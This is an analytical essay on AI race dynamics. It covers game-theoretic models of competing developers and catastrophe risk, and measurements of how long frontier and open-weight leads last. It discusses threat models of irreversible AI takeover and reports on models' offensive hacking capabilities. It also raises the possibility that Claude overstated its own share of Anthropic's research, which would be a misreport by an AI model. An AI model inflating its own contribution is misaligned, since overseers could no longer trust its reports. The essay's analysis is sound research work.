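The best-known model of this kind is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

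The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 2, the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. A second number, e, stands for enmity between teams. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

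Consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also costs it ε/n, because it would have won anyway with probability 1/n and its AI is now more likely to fail. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(e × n).

So if the number of teams doubles, each takes half as many precautions, unless μ is large enough for all of them to be fully safe. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by building an unsafe AI.

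Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2 and e at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in this model, which surprised the researchers. A team that knows everyone's capability can work out exactly how much safety it can maintain and still win. The leader's safety equals its margin over the second team divided by e. If it is ahead by 0.3 and e is 1, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If e is 0.5, the same margin allows a safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are can't set its safety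 level so precisely.

In the model, the outcome is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When teams don't hate each other much and skill matters little, making everyone's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If μ is 5 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five. The researchers still thought merging teams would usually help and dividing them would be useful only in very specific situations.

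In this model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so having five teams does not create five separate chances of failure. Adding teams changes the risk only by changing how teams behave. The opening arithmetic counted the separate chances of failure but left out behaviour.

### Three developers and a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, adds time. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At the start, each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. It uses 5 per cent for safety research and the rest for serving customers.

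In Gan's model, danger rises with the capability of the AI and the speed of progress, and falls as developers learn more about safety. Gan sums the monthly danger into a cumulative hazard, H, which gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or a probability of about 11 per cent. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. Without a catastrophe, each developer keeps the value of its own business, B, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership, Π, which Gan sets at three times B.

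Suppose one of three evenly matched developers is considering taking a month longer. Getting its money a month later reduces its expected payoff by 0.25 per cent, which is the monthly discount rate, r. Gan uses κ for the contest's sensitivity to a head start and sets it at about 0.075 per month, so each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^0.075, or about 1.08. A month's delay therefore lowers this developer's chance of the prize from 33.3 to about 31.7 per cent, which reduces its expected payoff by another 2.5 per cent, for a total of 2.75 per cent.

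In return, the developer makes everyone a little safer. Let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if all three took a month longer. One developer that waits alone removes only a third of V, because the other two carry on as before. It therefore waits only if V/3 is at least 2.75 per cent, which means that V has to be at least 8.25 per cent a month. With N developers the condition is

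V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is Π/(Π + NB), the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake. Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. In the main version of the model, the faster the developers race, the more a month's delay would help. So they spend more on research until V reaches the hurdle or they run out of computing power.

| | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle per month | Share spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
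|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Each added developer raises both parts of the hurdle, Nr and κ(N − 1)π. Nr grows because each developer bears a smaller fraction of the danger it creates. κ(N − 1)π grows because each developer has one more rival that could take the prize, even though the prize becomes a smaller part of what the industry has at stake.

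For comparison, Gan calculates what would happen if a common rule set the same research share for every developer to maximise their joint payoff. One of them would win the prize at any speed, and the joint payoff would include the whole hazard, so the hurdle would be r alone, or 0.25 per cent a month. Developers would use 0.06 per cent of their computing power for research, takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 per cent.

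That is a far larger improvement than removing a rival brings. Going from three developers to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, about as much as making all three spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety, which brings the risk down to 53.6 per cent. In this model, a government that can impose rules on every developer therefore has little reason to reduce their number.

Restraint by one developer reduces the risk by about a quarter as much as a common rule would. If one of three developers adopts the 0.06 per cent share alone, the others reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. The careful developer also gives up most of its chance of winning the prize.

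Gan also asks how much of the extra risk comes from the contest for the prize and how much from developers ignoring the danger to others. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, so the contest seems to explain 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Starting instead by making each developer count all the danger its own research creates cuts the risk to 33 per cent, and the contest then explains only 39 per cent of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, so the share of the gap each explains depends on which is removed first.

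### Whether each developer adds its own danger

The table assumes that the total hazard at a given speed is the same for any number of developers, so each of three developers contributes a third of it. Five developers are then no more dangerous than one working at the same pace, as would also be true if their failures were fully correlated. Like Armstrong and colleagues, Gan uses this version to isolate the effect on incentives.

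In another version, each developer carries the same hazard however many there are, equal to a third of the total for three. The hurdle then becomes 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π, or about 7.5 per cent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three and 8.0 for four. A fourth developer therefore makes the others race slightly less hard, but it also adds its own hazard. If all four raced at the pace of three, cumulative hazard would rise by a third and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 84 per cent. The slower pace lowers that figure slightly, but Gan finds that total risk still rises with each developer added, from one to five.

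Both versions therefore suggest that more developers mean more risk, in one because they race harder and in the other because there are more places where something can go wrong. Someone who thinks developers will fail together should worry mainly about the race, while someone who thinks their failures are independent should worry about both.

But each developer in the model has its own chips, so going from three developers to two removes a third of the industry's computing power, whereas a real merger would keep all the chips and put two companies' worth under one management. In Gan's equations, the speed of research at a given level of capability rises with the square root of computing power, so a merged company with twice the chips would progress about 41 per cent faster if it used the same share of them for research.

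Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, kept the industry's total resources fixed instead. They found that dividing the same pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of doom if somebody reaches AGI. Fragmentation is therefore dangerous even if new entrants bring no extra chips. They also found that beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off on average.

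Gan's model leaves income from customers during takeoff out of the developers' payoff. This serious omission becomes visible with four developers, who spend 95 per cent of their computing power on research, 5 per cent on safety and none on serving customers. Real companies need income from customers to pay for their chips and satisfy investors. That need would probably keep the research share well below 95 per cent, at least for a company that can't borrow on the promise of superintelligence, so the size of the increase from 75 to 81 per cent is less reliable than its direction.

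The common rule relies on another generous assumption, that computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do. It grows nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months, so a research share of 0.06 per cent is still enough to complete a takeoff in under six years. If chip production slowed when developers stopped racing, the takeoff would last much longer.

### When everyone publishes at once

Gan reaches the surprising result that risk falls if every developer immediately publishes each discovery about capability. They all then work from one shared frontier, so nobody can get ahead and win the prize by moving faster. Each developer's research also advances everyone's AI, so each has to weigh the full danger against its own impatience. The hurdle falls to r, as under the common rule, and the risk falls to about 6 per cent, regardless of the number of developers.

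Developers in the model race because they want to be first. Openness gives them all more ideas, but it also makes it impossible for any of them to be first. This result contradicts the common assumption that openness speeds up a race, and it supports the part of *AI 2040* in which companies publish their research.

Gan calls this an ideal case. A company that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, which improves its odds against each rival by about 25 per cent when κ is 0.075. Companies can also do secret research alongside what they publish. Published discoveries reach foreign developers, whom the model leaves out, and would also reach anyone who wanted to use them for an attack. The only catastrophe in the model is a developer losing control of its AI, so we can't infer from the result whether openness would make deliberate misuse more likely.

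### Where the 75 per cent comes from

The figures of 53, 75 and 81 per cent aren't estimates of how dangerous AI development is, and Gan doesn't present them that way. The three companies, the 18 months and the 75 per cent all come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026.

One of the proposals is to limit the risk that companies may take. To illustrate how such a limit might work, AI Futures Project supposed that a full-speed takeoff would last a year and a half and carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposed that strict risk assessments could reduce this to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. It calculated that with three companies, the average risk would be about 1 per cent a month. The team wrote that it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty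 of making AI safe.

Gan fitted the model to those numbers by scaling the danger so that a full-speed takeoff has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the benefit of safety research so that a 12-month pause lowers that chance to 40 per cent. Gan then assumed that three racing developers would spend half of their computing power on research, and chose κ to match. The table's figures for three developers are therefore inputs to the model, while those for two and four developers are its results.

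These results are sensitive to κ, which represents how much a month's head start helps an AI company win a lasting commercial lead. If κ is half as large, three developers spend 8 per cent of their computing power on research and the risk is 49 per cent, lower than for two developers in the main version. If κ is twice as large, they spend 95 per cent and the risk is 81 per cent, the same as for four developers in the main version. Nobody has measured κ, and a plausible error in it could change the risk more than adding a developer would.

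The model can't represent every reasonable view, either. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three developers settle on a research share of 50 per cent. According to Gan, the median forecasts of takeoff length published with the AI Futures Model, a takeoff model from the same team, range from 9 to 18 months, so the fitted version can't cover some of them. Keeping κ at 0.075 avoids this problem. With a nine-month takeoff, the developers' research share is then 95 per cent and the risk is 77 per cent.

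The fit also fails if the danger of a full-speed takeoff is below about 12 per cent. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk from AI were 5 to 10 per cent, but the surveys didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous. Gan also calculates a case in which the common rule lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 per cent. Removing the contest accounts for 69 per cent of that gap if it is done first, but only 20 per cent if it is done second.

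Gan's result best supports a narrow claim, that if developers share the danger and compete for a prize, adding another gives each of them a reason to go faster. It shouldn't count as a second estimate of how likely a catastrophe is when it appears beside a warning from AI Futures Project.

### Rivals who can respond

Developers in Gan's model choose a speed once and never change it, so none can slow down on condition that the others do. In two 2026 papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let firms make this kind of conditional choice, though most of their results are for only two firms.

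In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each firm choose a development speed between zero and a maximum, and change it at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of that maximum. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle, and danger rises the further the AI moves past that limit. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's AI improves.

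Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and the outcome depends on how it compares with two differences in profit growth. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − g)α. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, these differences are 0.5 and 1. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is worth the risk and the firms can't sustain a slow pace. If it is above 1, constant racing isn't stable, because a firm would sometimes slow down even if its rival didn't. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

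In the middle range, each company holds back because it knows its rival will race if it doesn't. Two selfish companies could therefore slow down without a government forcing them to, which can't happen in Gan's model. The results differ because of whether companies can observe and respond to each other, which has little to do with how many companies there are.

That threat works only if the rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between when a firm builds a model and when others can see it, which corresponds to the internal gap. If safety advances at half the maximum speed and the delay is six months, a firm that cheats gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out, and keeps that lead afterwards. In the middle range, the agreement can survive a short delay but may fail under a long one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators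 see what companies are doing internally, which would shorten the delay.

Information makes the race safer in this model, where a firm uses it to check that its rival is keeping to the agreement. It made the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team used it to decide how much to skimp on safety and had no later chance to punish anyone. Companies that can react to each other for months or years seem closer to the newer model, but the older one may be a better guide to the last weeks of a very fast takeoff, when nobody has time to respond.

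In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that cannot restart development once they stop. Only further development is dangerous, so once both firms stop, they can safely keep using the technology they have. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point, when the danger of going a little further first outweighs the profit a firm would gain if its rival stood still.

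Fudenberg and Koh note that this argument extends to more than two firms, though their worked examples have only two. In one example, a firm's market grows at a rate of 0.3 as its technology improves, and customers also move to whichever firm is ahead. When the two firms are level, one that advances while the other stands still raises its profits at a rate of 0.3 + 1/2, or 0.8. The danger starts at 0.2 and grows, reaching 0.8 after about 3.5 units of time. If five firms divided the customers by the same rule, each would have more customers to win over, so the gain would be 0.3 + 4/5, or 1.1, and the danger wouldn't reach that level until about 4.3 units. The chance of disaster by the latest stopping point would be 89 per cent, against 78 per cent with two firms. The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that even with perfect information, firms would go further before stopping if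 there were more of them.

Two rival firms may race until disaster strikes if a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, or if each suspects that the other will never stop. Strong enough suspicion makes this the only stable outcome. If suspicion is moderate, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm prefers not to stop until it has confirmed that the other has.

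Suspicion would probably be harder to overcome in a larger group. If each rival has a 10 per cent chance of being the kind that never stops, a firm with one rival faces a 10 per cent chance that its restraint will be useless. With four rivals, the chance that at least one never stops is 34 per cent. A two-firm model can show that cooperation is possible, but may make it look easier than it would be among five firms.

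### Models with a single frontier

Some of the most detailed models of takeoff include no rival developers. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which forecast a takeoff lasting several years, relates the computing power and software behind the largest AI training run to the share of human work that AI can do. In the model, investment and research speed up as AI takes over more work. The AI Futures Model also tracks a single frontier, from automated coding to AI that is better than top experts at nearly every mental task. Gan's model starts from a single frontier too, but adds rivals by giving each developer its own frontier.

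A single curve is a sensible simplification for estimating how fast AI will improve, but the same curve could describe one company alone at the frontier, keeping everything secret, or ten companies there together, sharing their discoveries. A few people would hold all the power only in the first case. To include a lead in such a model, the modeler has to add a second curve some months behind the first, so the length of the lead is an assumption.

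AI Futures Project's policy estimates have the same limitation. It used its model to calculate how progress would slow if companies had to use 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they published. The estimate doesn't cover how companies would compete under the rule, or whether one might gain by breaking it. AI Futures Project discusses cheating and Chinese competition separately, without modelling them.

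### What no model here can test

The models differ in how an extra developer could change the outcome, and each excludes something by construction that another includes.

| Model | Developers | How one more changes the risk | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number | Teams change how many precautions they take | Time to respond, and danger from the losers' AI |
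| Gan | Two or more | Developers race harder, or bring their own danger | Income from customers, changes of speed, foreign rivals |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Two | Not modelled | A third firm, and firms' choices about safety research |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Mostly two | Not worked out, though firms would probably stop later | Restarting after a stop, and safety research |
| Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model | One frontier | Not modelled | Competition between developers |

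None of the race models includes a trustworthy AI that stops another developer's dangerous one. In these models, everyone loses once a disaster begins. Buterin and others who want many developers believe the rest of the world could contain a failure. The models can't be used to test that belief because they leave out containment.

A rough calculation shows how much this omission could matter. Suppose again that each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of failure, and that each well-behaved system has a 50 per cent chance of stopping whatever has gone wrong. The risk is 10 per cent with one developer, since there is nobody else to help, and about 3 per cent with five. If each system's chance of stopping the failure is only 20 per cent, the risk with five developers rises to about 18 per cent, and a single developer would be safer.

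Competition would also raise each developer's chance of failure. If that chance rose from 10 to 20 per cent, the overall risk with five developers and the better chance of containment would be about 7 per cent, still below the 10 per cent with one developer. But if all five failed together, there would be no well-behaved system left to contain the others.

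## How long a lead lasts in frontier AI

Scenario writers and modellers mostly choose the length of a lead themselves, but researchers can measure part of it by comparing when different developers' models reached the same test scores. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the top model on one widely used index typically kept that position for about seven weeks. The best open-weight models were three to ten months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, depending on the year and the test. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones.

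These figures cover only models that outsiders could test. Companies also have models they haven't released, and a lead among those would matter most at the start of a takeoff.

### How followers catch up

A follower can catch up by learning how the leader built its model, training its own model on the leader's answers, getting hold of the leader's model itself, or waiting until it can afford to build one as good.

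Developers used to publish much of what a follower needed to catch up. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023, as Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They think that improvements in training now spread mainly through employees who change companies, but also through leaks and independent discovery.

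In distillation, a follower sends the leader's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires no inside knowledge and little more than a customer's access. It can bring the follower close behind the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake, because the answers reflect only what the leader's model can already do.

Someone who steals a model's parameters gets all of its abilities at once, but still needs chips to run it and doesn't learn how to train the next model. Publishing the parameters gives everyone the same abilities legally. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, so one company's advance quickly becomes available to the rest. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three frontier developers in the United States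 with a changing group of dozens in China. The best Chinese model can therefore stay a fairly constant distance behind even if no single Chinese company keeps up for long.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls these channels "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind others. The idea is much like Harms's slipstream effects. Besides distillation, drafting includes buying the kinds of specialised training data that American companies have found useful and copying methods they have shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. The second figure is rough because nobody can observe that situation. If it is about right, a short lag is only weak evidence that followers could keep up without drafting.

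### Why falling costs also help the leader

Waiting works because training gets cheaper. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy, and in 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown attribute such falls to cheaper computation and to algorithms that need less of it. If i is the money a developer spends, hardware turns it into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn those operations into performance:

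p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, so more actors can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance each year. They call this the performance effect, and it benefits the largest spender too.

For example, suppose that efficiency triples every year, and that a company spends $1 billion on each model, a smaller firm $10 million and a university group $100,000. None of them can afford a capability that would cost $3 billion today. The company can afford it after one year, the smaller firm after about five and the university group after about nine. But when the smaller firm gets it, the company can still buy a hundred times as much effective computation and may have moved on to capabilities nobody else has.

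Large developers have raised their spending on training. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Higher spending widens the gap between large and small developers unless the small ones increase their budgets just as fast.

The leader loses its advantage when better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from having the best one. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Where people compete directly, as in share trading, a slightly faster trader can take most of the profit. It is unclear whether hacking and weapons design are more like reading digits or trading shares, and the answer may differ between them. Even an excellent model might not find a cure for a poison that a weaker model had designed.

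The access effect is therefore the main concern for the risk of destruction by small groups, because it keeps adding people who can do a particular dangerous thing. The performance effect can keep one developer ahead of all these people, which makes it the main concern for the risk of domination.

### How many could build it

The size of the access effect depends on how fast costs fall, and researchers disagree about the rate. If the cost of a fixed capability falls 3-fold a year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $111 million in two years. If it falls 16-fold a year, the same model would cost $3.9 million.

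To estimate the number of possible builders from this, suppose that five organisations can afford to spend $1 billion and that halving the price doubles the number that can afford it.

| Years from now | Cost at 3-fold a year | Possible builders | Cost at 16-fold a year | Possible builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 5 | $1 billion | 5 |
| 1 | $333 million | 15 | $63 million | 80 |
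| 2 | $111 million | 45 | $3.9 million | 1,280 |
| 3 | $37 million | 135 | $244,000 | about 20,000 |

After two years, governments could plausibly watch 45 organisations but would find it very hard to watch 1,280. Both numbers in the table are too high, because a builder also needs skilled engineers and good data. The table also counts only organisations that could build what the leaders have today, and the leaders would have better systems by then.

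Data from Epoch AI suggest why it is hard to settle how fast the training computation needed for a given capability falls. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored higher on Epoch's index of AI capabilities than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 with about a sixth of the training computation, a fall of roughly 3-fold a year. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5's release, with an estimated eleventh of the computation. At face value, that is a fall of more than 100-fold a year.

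The second figure is hardly plausible as a long-term rate. Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's computation speculative, and OpenAI may have used more than it needed. Other companies had also shown what was possible before Moonshot did its work. Calculations like this reflect both how fast the technology improves and how much easier it is to follow than to lead, so only a developer with someone to follow gets the full reduction.

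### What keeps a leader ahead

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, yet China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. The lag should be longer if only computing power and efficiency mattered. If efficiency and China's computing power both triple every year, China's effective computing power grows 9-fold a year and would take about 15 months to grow 16-fold and reach the present American level. If efficiency triples every year but China's computing power doesn't grow, it would take two and a half years.

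The comparison is crude, because a country's total computing power differs from the size of its largest training run. Still, 15 months is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for China if it couldn't draft, which makes it more plausible that drafting accounts for much of the difference.

More chips also give the leader an advantage that model rankings don't measure. If a Chinese company stole the best American model and had a sixteenth of the leader's chips, it could run only a sixteenth as many copies. Its model would be as capable as the leader's, but it would have far fewer copies doing research, so it might soon fall behind again in a takeoff driven by automated research.

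Secrecy about methods slows the spread of ideas, and restricted release slows distillation because outsiders can't train on answers they never see. ChinaTalk makes a related point about American companies that hold their models back longer for testing. If following American releases saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies wait six more months before each release, the Chinese developers also get the material they learn from about six months later. The true gap might then stay the same or even widen, although American progress would look slower to the public.

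A company that restricts the release of a model loses income from customers, as advocates of wide diffusion emphasise. It can reduce that loss by selling access while blocking accounts that seem to be collecting the model's answers for distillation. Blocking probably delays followers rather than stopping them, because customers who want training data can look much like those with ordinary questions.

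### How often the top model changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, for about a year. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, according to an analysis by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay since GPT-4's, at just over three months.

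The 17 changes in the lead are counted by model, so a company can add to the count by replacing its own leading model with a better one. In Epoch's scores, GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead in April 2026 from GPT-5.4 Pro, also an OpenAI model, so OpenAI led for longer than either model did. Some of the changes may also be noise, because many of the margins are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5.4 Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.1 points in March, when the uncertainty range for each was about ten points wide.

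The leading companies are also close together on other measures. In March 2026, four American companies were within 25 points of each other on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, according to Stanford's institute for AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). Arena uses the same rating system as competitive chess, so a model with a 25-point lead would win only about 54 per cent of the time.

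A lead in a dangerous ability has closed almost as fast. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of the simulated computer networks that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test hacking. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it too. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in a few weeks as a response, so the two companies were presumably working towards the same ability at the same time. That fits a few close rivals better than followers who simply copy.

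### How far behind the followers are

For each date, Epoch measures how far the best open-weight model available lags behind the best model overall. It looks for the most recent time when the best model overall was not clearly better than that open-weight model. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older model if it beats that model in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

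This test is lenient toward the follower. It gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, compared with three months for 2023 to October 2025. If the open-weight model's own score has to be higher than the leader's, the lag rises to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro scored in November 2025, so Kimi was at least five months behind on the stricter test.

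The gap in scores was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So a follower can be four months behind by one reasonable definition and more than eight months behind by another. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes a similar distinction using a different index. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on that index. This matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

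The lag has varied a lot. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3, which came more than a year later. But DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by only four months. Imitating the new method was evidently easier than catching up with GPT-4, although R1 didn't match OpenAI's model in every respect.

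Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability is worth measuring separately because it is how long defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that it estimates would take an expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model from November 2025, almost seven months earlier.

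In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months, so the followers seemed to be catching up. AISI warned, however, that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The simulated networks also have no defenders, so completing an attack on one is easier than breaking into a well-protected company. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but judged it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

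In a newer measurement from 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on hacking.

| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed, general ability | 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
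| Open-weight and closed, hacking | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| Open-weight and closed, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight and closed, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | Epoch AI |

AISI and Epoch use different tests for hacking, so a change of a month or two between their figures is weak evidence that the lag narrowed and then widened. The lag on hacking was probably at least four months through 2026, and nobody has shown it disappearing.

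A follower can still do harm despite such a lag. Epoch reported at the end of October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker exploiting this delay needs only a model good enough to finish before the update arrives, even if better models exist. Some capable models can also run outside a data centre. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier's performance within about a year.

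### Months and percentages

People who say the followers have nearly caught up often give the gap as a percentage. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. Stanford HAI put the gap between closed and open-weight models at 3.3 per cent in March, but that gap had widened from 0.5 per cent in August 2024.

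Percentage gaps between Arena ratings are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. A gap of 3.3 per cent on a 1,500-point rating is about 50 points, which means the higher-rated model would win 57 per cent of comparisons. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 2 per cent without any change in the models. A 3 per cent gap and a seven-month lag can both be correct, but the lag is more useful for comparing a lead with the length of a takeoff.

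Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of American export controls and measures against distillation. This is a forecast, but the lag does depend partly on policy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes extending the American lead through tighter chip controls, action against distillation and better protection of model parameters.

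It is less clear whether a longer lead would make anyone slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without an agreed amount, each extra month of lead could become a reason to seek another. Amodei's limit may be too strict, since a follower that relies on the leader's progress would slow down somewhat when the leader did.

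### What public rankings miss

Epoch says its four-month figure may be too low for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. Companies also don't always release their best models, so the index has no scores for those models. For example, Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, without a score.

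Release dates can even put developers in the wrong order. Suppose company A finishes a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in June. Company B finishes an equally good model in April and releases it in May. Public rankings would show B a month ahead, although A had the capability three months earlier. A's lead could also be growing if it used the months before release to improve its next model.

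The internal gap also means that public release dates can understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If closed companies typically wait three months before releasing a model and open-weight developers release theirs at once, a public lag of four months means a real lag of seven. Any additional delay by closed companies, whether for safety testing or commercial reasons, adds to the real lag in the same way. But open-weight developers may hold back models too, so outsiders can't correct the figures just by adding a few months.

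IFP lists the internal gap among the risks of automating AI research because it could give a leading company a large economic advantage, or a more specific advantage in hacking or persuasion.

### Whether automated research is lengthening leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to the index, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index rates each kind of task from level 0, where AI has no part, to level 5, where it works with no human involved. "Leads" is level 4, at which Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, but none had reached level 5.

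To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. If Claude overrated its own contribution, the result would be too high. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent may also look more sudden than it was, because a modest improvement can move many tasks from just below level 4 to just above it.

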